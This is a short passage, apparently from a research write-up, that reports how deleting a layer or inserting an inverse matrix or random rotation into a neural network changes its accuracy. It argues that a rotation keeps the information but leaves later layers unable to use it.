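| None | 36.0 |
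| Layer deleted | 37.8 |
| Inverse matrix inserted | 37.5 |
| Random rotation inserted | about 25, as for guessing |

The inverse matrix and the rotation are both reversible, so in exact arithmetic neither changes the hidden state's mutual or linearly usable information about the answer. The gain from the inverse is small and was found in one layer and for one subject, but the damage from the rotation is not small. Sharma and colleagues kept the size of the activations within about 10% in every case. All the information remained after the rotation, but the remaining layers could no longer use it.
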